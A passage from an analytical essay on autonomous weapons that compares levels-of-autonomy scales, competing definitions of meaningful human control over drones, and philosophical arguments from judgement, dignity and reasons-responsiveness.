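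Sophistication still affects control indirectly, because it can make a weapon's behavior harder to predict. A commander who knows which emissions a Harpy responds to can predict fairly exactly what would attract it. Predicting what a network trained on thousands of photographs will classify as a military vehicle is harder, even though the more advanced system may make fewer mistakes.

### A scale for software agents

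*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) covers computer programs that browse the web, write documents and run code for someone. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An "operator" in this scheme is in charge at all times and calls on the agent for help, so the word implies much less delegation than it does for drones.

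The roles differ partly in how a user can interrupt. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment. A consultant may be unable to take over, but can pause the agent, ask for changes and have it repeat a step. Similarly, some drone operators can take the controls, while others can only call off the attack. Repeating a step corrects a mistake only if the result can be undone. An operator can't reverse a strike on the wrong vehicle the way a user can replace a research plan they dislike.

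Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. The distinction applies well to weapons, because a manufacturer's proof that a drone can choose targets accurately is not by itself a reason to let it choose them.

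But Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, and that part of the scale would be dangerous to apply to weapons. It makes sense when programs pass tasks to each other. On a drone, though, one piece of software could approve another's targets and the system would still count as having an approver. A scale for weapons has to specify that the approver is a person.

### Three drones on the four functions

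The table compares three drones by how far software performs each of the four functions, ignoring minor help such as keeping the aircraft level. A pilot flies the first by remote control. The second homes in on a target that its operator has marked on the screen, as many drones in Ukraine do. The third searches an area by itself and attacks what it finds.

| Function | Piloted drone | Drone that homes on a marked target | Drone that searches by itself |
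|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: the pilot points the camera | Low until the operator marks the target, then high | High: software scans the area |
| Analysing it | Low: the pilot works out what the picture shows | Low until the marking, then high, as software keeps track of the object | High: software classifies what it detects |
| Deciding | Low: the pilot chooses the target | Low: the operator chooses the target | High: software chooses among its detections |
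| Acting | Low: the pilot steers and attacks | High: the drone flies the last stretch | High: the drone flies to the target and attacks |

The first two drones have a human in the loop and the third does not. If its designers added a radio link and a button, the third drone could wait for approval before it attacks. Its score for deciding would then fall to level 5 of the ten and its other three scores would stay high, but all three drones would have a human in the loop.

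Each of the three drones might approach the same grey van outside a farmhouse. The first drone's pilot has followed the van for ten minutes and watched two children climb out, so she can take them into account. The second drone's operator may also have seen the children, but if they return after she has marked the van, she can help them only if she can still call the drone off. The third drone's operator sees one image of the van, labelled "military vehicle". She was not watching when the children got out, and the software had no category for them.

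All three press a button, and the logs may record the same thing for each. The pilot decided to attack the van based on what she had seen. The second operator decided to attack it no matter what happened in the last few seconds of flight. The third decided that the label was believable. If the van turns out to belong to a family, an investigator can't tell these decisions apart by asking whether there was a human in the loop.

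Official assurances can be ambiguous in the same way. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial in which seven companies' drones had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The ministry adds that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". A person could make that decision by marking the vehicle, by confirming that the drone has found the right one, or by sending the drone out. Only marking the vehicle matches the second drone in the table.

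One reported case resembles the third drone without a button. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The test took place about two years before New Scientist reported it in June 2026. The account comes from a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, as Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) notes, so it deserves some caution.

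The Bakhmut case also shows a weakness in the coding. A drone ordered to destroy everything has little need to identify what it detects. One would probably still rate its analysis as highly automated, because no person does any, but the same rating would apply to software that carefully distinguishes soldiers from farmers. The coding records how people and machines divide the four functions, but not whether each function is performed at all.

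### The Swedish drone and its map

A drone test in Sweden in January 2026, which the technology press reported in September, is harder to classify. According to InternetUA, a small BAE Systems drone with software from the Swedish company Scaleout flew over a test range and detected several objects. The drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People had defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but never intervened.

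Reports emphasised different parts of this. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes drones that "require no human input". A day later, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) added that the drone relied on "a human-drawn map". Both can be right, because they concern different steps. Nobody chose the engineering vehicle during the flight, but people had decided beforehand where the software would choose a target and under what conditions.

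The label "NATO-backed" also suggests more than it should. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that NATO's innovation accelerator selected Scaleout in February 2025 with a project on aerial reconnaissance. That selection does not mean NATO endorses a drone that picks its own targets.

The Swedish drone looks the same on the four functions as the one that searches by itself. The standby pilot put a human on the loop during the test. If he could see which target the software had chosen and had time to stop the attack, the test was at about level 6 of the ten. Without a radio link, nobody could have stopped the attack, just as nobody could have called back the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. Such software is attractive mainly because it works without a link. The same drone with the same settings would have a human on the loop at the test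 range and out of the loop at the front. The level depends on the people and the radio link as well as the machine, so a buyer cannot determine it from the drone alone.

The map is even harder to classify. According to the reading In den Bosch gave in Geneva, the drone is still an autonomous weapon system despite the map, because the software worked out which object to attack. But the software has almost nothing to choose from when the map encloses one car park with a single known vehicle, and an enormous choice when it encloses a city. The drone gets the same code in both cases, because the software performs all four functions.

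People also decided what the software should prefer. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter test at Karlskoga in Sweden. This may be a different flight, since the paper names another aircraft and other targets, namely a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software scores and ranks detected objects by criteria that people can set for each mission. Whoever sets the criteria makes a decision about targets, such as how much a radar vehicle counts against a command vehicle, without knowing which vehicles will be there. Scaleout mentions no criterion for nearby civilians, though a test range would have little need for one.

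The ranking keeps changing during the flight. Scaleout explains that if an object with a higher score comes into view, the system can respond without an operator. This makes supervision more demanding than the phrase "on the loop" suggests. A pilot who has checked the drone's target and found nothing wrong would have to notice that the drone has switched targets, then check the new one.

### Why one number misleads

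The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. The board argued that people take a level to describe a whole vehicle, but a mission involves many functions, and a machine can perform some while a person performs others. A system can therefore be at several levels at once, and the levels can change from one phase of the mission to the next.

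Reports from Ukraine support the board. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software there that greatly improves particular functions, such as recognising targets in drone footage or navigating the last stretch. But such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. The drone that homes on a marked target also changes its profile mid-flight, when the operator marks the target and the software takes over.

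Averaging a drone's scores across the four functions hides which functions are automated. Suppose one drone scores 9 for acquiring information, 9 for analysing it, 1 for deciding and 1 for acting, and another scores 1, 1, 9 and 9. Both average 5, but a person makes the decisions for the first drone, based on what software has found and labelled, while software decides whom the second attacks after a person has done all the looking and interpreting. Averaging is also mathematically unsound because the levels are only ranked. The step from 5 to 6, where silence starts to mean consent, may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

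All four scores are needed, with a note of when they change. Reporting only the level for deciding, where people choose whom to attack, is better than reporting an average. But it would give the pilot and the operator who marks a target the same score, even though one of them may lose the ability to change her mind. It would also leave out whether software has analysed the picture, in which case a person who decides at level 1 may be relying entirely on the software's labels.

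The board wanted designers to consider how people and computers share the work in each phase of a mission and at each rank, from the commander down to the operator. This includes the commander, whom the four functions leave out. In the preface to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, Brigadier General Henrik Sommer similarly writes that truly autonomous systems do not exist outside science fiction, and that autonomy is a capability of a system that operates amid organisations, policies and human control. This is a useful corrective to headlines about machines acting alone, but a drone can be part of an elaborate organisation in which nobody looks at the target.

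The scales remain useful for narrower purposes, such as comparing versions of the same drone. Scaleout says that its software can run at different levels of autonomy depending on the mission and the rules of engagement, so a drone may search and report without approaching anything. After a strike by such a drone, an investigator would want to know which functions were switched on, and the four-function profile is a compact way to record that. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue certificates of autonomy to developers of software agents. A certificate for a drone with adjustable software would have to cover every setting, because a commander could change the level before take-off.

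Legislators can use a level to set a minimum of human control. A rule that no drone may go above level 5 when choosing a target would forbid attacks that proceed because nobody objected, and an inspector could check compliance by seeing what the drone does when the operator does nothing. The rule would still let an operator approve forty labels an hour, so legislators would also need rules about the operator's time and information. Experimenters can use the scales too, by raising the level of one function, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many of the machine's mistakes people still catch.

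## What meaningful human control is said to require

A rule about levels of autonomy cannot ensure that the person who approves a strike knows anything about the target. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what such a rule leaves out, but people still disagree about what it covers.

According to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in 2013, in a report on British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. In May 2014 it was a major theme at the first United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. It cared less about the word "meaningful", and accepted "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as roughly equivalent.

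*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) explains why the phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to governments. People can understand it without technical knowledge, and it is vague enough for states that disagree to use it in the same negotiation. It also let diplomats move from arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins to asking how much control people should keep over any weapon.

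It is less clear what the requirement would add to the law. On a modest view, it adds nothing and only describes how people must design and use weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict. On what Horowitz and Scharre call the maximalist view, it is a separate principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Only the maximalist view would rule out a drone that nobody controlled but that never attacked unlawfully. No such drone exists, but the example distinguishes people who want control because it prevents mistakes from people who would want it even if it did not.

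### The definitions compared

Article 36 asked that the operator and the planners of an attack have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object is a proposed target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. It also asked that a person start the attack by a positive action, so silence is not enough, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

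The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey helped to found, set a stricter standard in 2014. It required a commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. It also required that person to have enough time to deliberate about the target and a way to call off the attack quickly.

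Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have hardly ever met this standard. People have attacked places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argue that a definition that rules out most weapons in history cannot explain what is new about autonomous ones. They are right about full awareness, but their point about the rock is less convincing, because a rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed it. A drone may circle for hours and then choose among objects its operator has never seen, so being able to stop it is much more useful.

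Horowitz and Scharre's own definition also has three elements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough to give operators effective control. Horowitz and Scharre leave out accountability because they expect it to follow when these conditions hold.

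In 2016 the researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 published a fuller list, which covers the machine as well as the people and again includes the possibility of intervening. The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

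| Element | Article 36 (2013) | Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Roff and Moyes (2016) | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know | The target area, the reason for proposing this object, the aims and the effects | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure the attack is lawful | The outcome sought, how the technology works, and the context | What the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions |
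| What people must do | Start the attack by a positive action | Make an informed, conscious decision | Act in time | Exercise an "appropriate" level of judgement |
| Stopping an attack | Not listed | Not required after launch | People must be able to intervene in time | The system must stop or ask the operator if it cannot keep within set limits |
| The machine | Not listed | Design and testing must ensure effective control | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Tested against adversaries who adapt, with a readily understandable interface |
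| Accountability | Those who assess and execute the attack answer for its outcome | Follows from the other elements | Must meet a certain standard | People must use the weapon with care and according to the law |

The most important difference is in the first row. Article 36 wants the operator to know why a particular object is a target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American formula requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. So a commander who understands a drone well, and has good reason to send it to search a certain area, may have exercised appropriate judgement before anyone knows which objects it will find. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

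American officials deliberately chose a flexible word, "appropriate". A 2018 government paper explains that the appropriate level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Article 36's word, "adequate", also leaves the amount of information unspecified. Horowitz and Scharre at least offer a test, since an investigator could ask an operator what she knew that made the strike lawful.

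The directive's wording may soon change, or may have changed already. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a version that, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), revised the policy without radically changing it. It had not been updated again by late March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the memorandum also directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. Also in June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill also urges the department to "maximize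 uses" of the technology.

Other governments word the requirement differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from a British directive and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. In September 2025, 42 states asked the Geneva group for "meaningful human control", but Australia was not among them. The group's text now mentions both control and judgement, so supporters of either term can cite it.

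### The light bulb and the button

Horowitz and Scharre explain the word "meaningful" with a case they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro. A woman sits in a room with a light bulb and a button. She is told to press the button whenever the bulb lights up, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but she knows nothing about what she is attacking or why.

On most scales of autonomy she would count as an operator who approves every strike, and she takes the positive action that Article 36 asks for. But she lacks information about the target, and more time would not help her, because she cannot learn anything about it from the bulb. Even if the bulb lit up only for lawful targets, she would not be the reason the attacks were lawful, because the weapon would fire at the same moments if a wire replaced her.

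A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre think he is still in control. He combines the sensor data with what he knows about the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate, and unlike the woman with the button, he might decide not to fire.

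The line is harder to draw for soldiers who storm a building and have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. They may react as quickly as the woman with the button, and much of their reaction comes from drill. But they can see the person in front of them, and good training makes them hold fire when that person is a child. An operator who has two seconds to approve the label "hostile vehicle" seems closer to the woman with the button, because the operator's screen would look the same if the label were wrong.

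Pressing a button for each target may not be necessary for control either. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each target. People set the rules, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre treat this as meaningful control, partly because such systems have been in service for decades with little controversy. But a lack of controversy is weak evidence of control. They also mention that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

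Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough when AI identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The argument from judgement

Why should a person control the strike at all? One answer is that lawful attacks require a kind of judgement that only people have. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

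1. An attack is lawful only if the attackers meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. In many places, meeting these duties depends on context, such as what people intend and what the attack is for, as well as on what sensors register.
3. Machines cannot assess such context well enough, now or in the foreseeable future.
4. So, in those places, a person must make the assessment.

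In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives examples for the second premise. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window might be hanging up laundry or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers tell which from behaviour and social cues, whereas software, in his view, compares pixels with learned patterns and does not judge. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify, so his argument applies mainly to ground combat.

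Ramos's own experience complicates the case for human judgement. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his patrol. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He had context, experience and several sources that agreed, and he still made the wrong decision. He thinks software that compared the sources and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he would not have let it decide.

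The third premise could stop being true as technology improves. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite vision systems that, under adversarial testing, mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Those tests predate 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. Their more lasting point is that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than the average soldier may still make some that almost any soldier would have caught.

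The roboticist Ronald Arkin pointed out that soldiers have often broken the law of armed conflict, partly out of fear, anger and frustration. A machine has no such feelings. It might aim more precisely, and its designers could give it more cautious rules about when to fire. Arkin concluded that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the law better than human soldiers do. If he is right, anyone who wants human control only to keep attacks lawful should give it up wherever the machine does better.

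But Arkin's claim depended on engineers first solving "daunting problems", such as making software much better at telling targets apart, and he did not assume that they would succeed. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the right comparison is with a properly trained and conscientious soldier. The comparison with a frightened soldier is particularly doubtful for drones, because remote control has already removed much of the fear by putting pilots at distant control stations, out of danger. This is less true of pilots near the front in Ukraine, who are often targets themselves.

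Armed forces could combine cautious software with human judgment by using a drone that attacks only if both its software and its operator accept the target. Suppose the operator would wrongly accept one unlawful target in ten and the software one in twenty. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in 200. The drone would also miss more lawful targets, which is a disadvantage for the side using it. The benefit depends on the operator judging each target herself, because if she simply followed the software, their mistakes would not be independent.

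This is a better reason for keeping a person involved than the claim that machines will never be able to judge. But it doesn't justify having an operator approve each shot at an incoming rocket, because she can't improve the decision and has no time to try.

### The argument from dignity

Other opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the machine never hit a civilian. Their argument concerns the person it kills, who may be a soldier and a perfectly lawful target:

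1. Even in war, someone who kills a person must acknowledge that the victim is a person.
2. Only a moral agent who decides whether the victim should live or die can do this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, no moral agent makes that decision.
4. So the killing wrongs the victim, however accurate the weapon is.

Robert Sparrow defends a version of this, building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He holds that attackers have a relationship with the people they attack, which is missing when a machine decides. He finds the absence of any human intention "profoundly disrespectful".

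The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a lion does not disrespect the animal it hunts, and neither does a robot that attacks because of its program. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier can also decide to spare someone he could lawfully shoot. Unlike a lion, a drone is sent by people, so any disrespect in killing by drone presumably comes from those who decided to use it that way.

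A more difficult reply is that existing weapons already kill without regard for the victim. Gunners who shell a trench do not know who is in it, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. If these deaths do not violate anyone's dignity, it is hard to see why death by drone would.

The artillery shell is a better example for critics of the dignity argument than the landmine, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines, though largely because of the harm to civilians. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunners at least decided to attack a particular trench, and so decided about the people in it, whereas nobody makes such a decision about the trench that a searching drone finds.

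This seems right, but it weakens the argument. If shelling is compatible with dignity, then a human decision that covers the victims is enough, even if the attackers never see them or know anything about them. A commander who sends a drone against a particular line of tanks has made such a decision, even if no one is watching when the drone arrives. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some limited autonomous targeting is consistent with dignity. They also extend the argument to decisions about property, where it is much less plausible, because a drone that chooses between two empty radar vehicles doesn't disrespect anyone.

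If an autonomous drone would kill fewer bystanders than a piloted one, anyone who holds that accuracy is irrelevant must accept more deaths out of concern for how people are killed. The bystanders might well prefer the autonomous drone, but some people would accept the extra deaths, as they accept that police may not torture suspects even when torture would save lives.

### A decision for each attack

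Asaro argues that the law already implies that a human being must judge every individual decision to use lethal force. He derives this from the rights to dignity that underlie the Geneva Conventions and other documents. Sharkey wants a person to deliberate about each target before an attack. Neither settles exactly when the person must decide, but both want the decision made close to the event and would not accept a plan approved the day before as a substitute.

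The Dutch researcher Mark Roorda defends the opposite view in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's NATO volume. He notes that armed forces make most decisions about a strike before anyone launches a weapon. The commander sets the aims, and the staff then study possible targets, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and consider the law. If they cannot be confident that an autonomous weapon would act lawfully in that place, they must not choose it. If they can, Roorda argues, people have exercised control, and nobody needs to approve the target again during the flight. The Dutch government has taken a similar position, which it calls the "wider loop".

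In some attacks by crewed aircraft, the pilot already carries out a decision made by others. Lawyers, staff and commanders select a fixed target in advance, and the pilot who bombs it may know little about why they chose it. Planners can also know things the operator does not, such as the attack's purpose. But the operator may see a school bus that was not there when the commander approved the plan.

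The difference is clearest when the target changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks its reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A commander who approved an attack on a formation in an open field has not considered an attack on a single tank parked beside a clinic. Asaro and Sharkey would want a person to decide again before the swarm hunts for the tanks one by one. On Roorda's view, whether the swarm may do so would depend on whether the planners had expected the tanks to scatter and had checked the places they might go.

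According to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if he can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave it and would not occur if he didn't. This definition doesn't require the order to come late. But Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the commander can rely on such control only if he has good reason to believe that the battlefield still resembles his picture of it. A bridge will probably be where it was yesterday, but the enemy may move a radar next to a hospital during the up to nine hours that the Harpy NG, a later version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone, can search.

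Roorda's view works well for fixed targets in places that change slowly, but badly for targets that no one identified before launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same criticism of the Dutch position. They add that a state that gives up all influence over a weapon after launch still owes civilians constant care but cannot provide it.

The demand for a decision about each attack is hard to apply because it is not obvious what counts as one attack. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad sent into a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules, a local commander authorises the mission, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. Any of these decisions could be the one that matters. Requiring a separate decision for every shot would rule out defensive systems that fire at dozens of rockets. But if one decision can cover a whole operation, Asaro and Sharkey have conceded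 most of what Roorda wants. A workable rule has to fall between these, probably with one decision for each target or small group of targets.

### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that human control should serve the same three functions for every weapon. A person must be able to prevent harm when the weapon fails, it must remain possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives. They think the amount of control needed to fulfil these functions varies between weapons, and that it is a mistake to look for one standard that suits them all.

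How much human control a weapon requires depends on what it does, where it operates and how it works. The first factor covers whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether people chose its targets in advance, and whether those targets are or contain human beings. The most important consideration about where it operates is whether civilians may be present. A weapon is less predictable, and so requires more control, if its software has learned to make decisions, if it can search for long periods, or if it coordinates with others in a swarm.

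To specify how much more is required, they adapt Sharkey's five levels of human control and write if-then rules that set the minimum level for given facts. For instance, if a system only defends against objects such as rockets and operates in a well-ordered environment, it is enough for a person to supervise it and be able to override its choices. Where states have not agreed on such a rule, the default is that a person must choose every target, either unaided or from a list that software proposes.

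They suggest a few exceptions that states might agree on:

- A person may supervise and veto, without approving each target, only if the weapon is purely defensive and does not target people.
- Software may select the target and ask for approval if people already chose it during planning. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- The same level of control may be enough against human targets in places without civilians, such as parts of the high seas or a desert. Someone can then still check whether an enemy has surrendered or is wounded.

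A weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement would not be acceptable, even within boundaries that people set. Amoroso and Tamburrini say, however, that such a weapon may be acceptable if the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. Their example is several missiles that are fired together at a specific line of tanks and coordinate to avoid hitting the same one. Although each missile picks its own tank, the person who launched them chose the whole line.

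The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case when it searches a box on the map for vehicles. Its operator must believe that there are targets in the box, because the missile cannot circle and wait. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini think that the missile selects the target, and they would not make an exception for it. An early version could work only this way and was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

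This position handles the difficult cases better than its rivals. It allows the rocket defences that would be forbidden if a person had to decide on every shot. It would also rule out a drone like the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, which flew into a city without a radio link and relied on software to recognise its target. It implies that the commander's original choice no longer covers the scattered tanks, so someone has to choose again.

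Amoroso and Tamburrini propose levels of control that are open to the same objection as Sharkey's, that the operator's time and information can matter more than the level. They partly answer it by asking for software that can explain its suggestions and for operators who know where the software tends to fail. Their exception for deserts is riskier than it sounds, because people live in and travel through many deserts.

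The strict default is the most contentious part. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and to restrict the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead forbid whatever states have not expressly allowed. An army facing heavy jamming could then not use any drone that loses contact before a person has chosen its target, unless other states, possibly including its enemy, agreed to an exception. Governments could avoid this difficulty by applying the same scheme in their own weapons reviews, but each could then change its criteria when they became inconvenient. Amoroso and Tamburrini noticed this weakness in the American directive, which let senior officials override its limits on autonomous targeting.

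## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules set out how much a person must do before each kind of weapon may attack, but they don't explain why doing these things amounts to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose that people control a machine if its behaviour depends in the right way on human reasons. This means the machine would have behaved differently if people had had good reason to want something else. Neither the number of approvals nor the distance between the person and the machine determines whether this condition is met.

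The theory has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons. The tracing condition, which concerns who can answer for a strike, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

### Why they start from free will

Philosophers of free will have long asked when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. Incompatibilists think people cannot be responsible for actions that result entirely from causes such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, conclude that people have a special power to escape such causes. Others, called free will sceptics, conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even for actions that result entirely from such causes.

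Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a compatibilist view without claiming to settle the general debate. Scepticism about responsibility would not help them, because if nobody is ever responsible, an autonomous drone cannot make anyone less so. They also avoid libertarianism, which rests responsibility on a power that only humans have and so might imply that responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision. That does not seem to follow, since a libertarian can say that a commander who freely launches a drone is responsible for what it foreseeably does. The better reason for choosing compatibilism is practical. Compatibilists ask what the process leading to an action is sensitive to, and the same question applies to a process that runs partly through software.

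Some compatibilist views set too low a standard for meaningful human control. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume required only that a person's own desires and intentions cause the action, without outside force. By that standard, the woman who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up controls the weapon, because she means to press the button. Present-day compatibilists also require a capacity for rational control, partly because people with serious mental disorders act on their own desires too.

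### Guidance control

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a capacity they called guidance control. It requires that the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process that led the person to do it, be the person's own and respond to reasons. A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person acting on it would recognise and follow a strong reason to act or not to act.

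The requirement to respond to reasons excludes actions that come from phobias, powerful drugs, addiction or brain damage. For instance, a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows he ought to help, but his fear keeps him indoors. The fear would have kept him there despite almost any reason to go out, so he lacks guidance control.

The requirement of ownership excludes manipulation, such as brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. A brainwashed person may respond flexibly to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she can't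 blame it for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza were writing about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their idea by drawing on philosophers who think that a person's mind can include tools and surroundings. They treat the drone, its software, the screens and the people as parts of one mechanism through which people act. They then turn the requirement to respond to reasons into the tracking condition, and the requirement of ownership into the tracing condition.

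Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can properly meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirements. Responsible agents can give reasons when others challenge them, and can answer blame with a justification or with remorse. A machine that turns inputs into outputs does neither. She takes this to support the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they are. She is right that a drone cannot meet the requirements by itself, but the theory requires only that the people and the drone meet them together. Her conclusion also depends on the premise that a commander who uses such a drone gives up his authority rather than exercising it through the machine.

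### Tracking the facts and tracking the reasons

The tracking condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices lie between the people and the effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make "responsive" precise.

Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose you watch a tennis final on television, see Federer win match point against Nadal, and switch off. In fact, rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief that he is champion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick concluded that a belief counts as knowledge only if it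 would have changed with the facts.

The same idea applies to a drone's sensors and software. Let P mean "children are present at the target" and B mean "the system reports children". The symbol □→ stands for "if this were so, that would be so", and ¬ means "not". The system tracks the presence of children if both of these hold:

1. ¬P □→ ¬B: if no children were present, the system would not report any.
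2. P □→ B: if children were present, the system would report them.

Software that always reports "no children" meets only the first condition, and software that always reports children meets only the second. Both conditions concern what would happen, so the ordinary if-then statement of formal logic is too weak to express them, because it counts as true whenever its first part is false. A drone with a broken camera flying over an empty field would pass the test "if there are children, it reports them" because there are none. Under Nozick's version, the result depends on what the drone would have reported if there had been children.

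The theory requires a system to track the moral reasons of the relevant people as well as the facts, and to act on those reasons. A drone that tracked only the facts could detect children perfectly and attack anyway. A system that met the full requirement would hold fire when the relevant people would have decisive reason to spare the target, and would change its behaviour if the facts changed so that this reason no longer applied. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the law may allow soldiers to attack.

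A system can also carry out its operator's every command without being responsive to her reasons. For example, the picture from a remotely piloted drone may be too blurred to show her that children are present, and she would have given a different command if she had seen them.

### The classifier that detected snow

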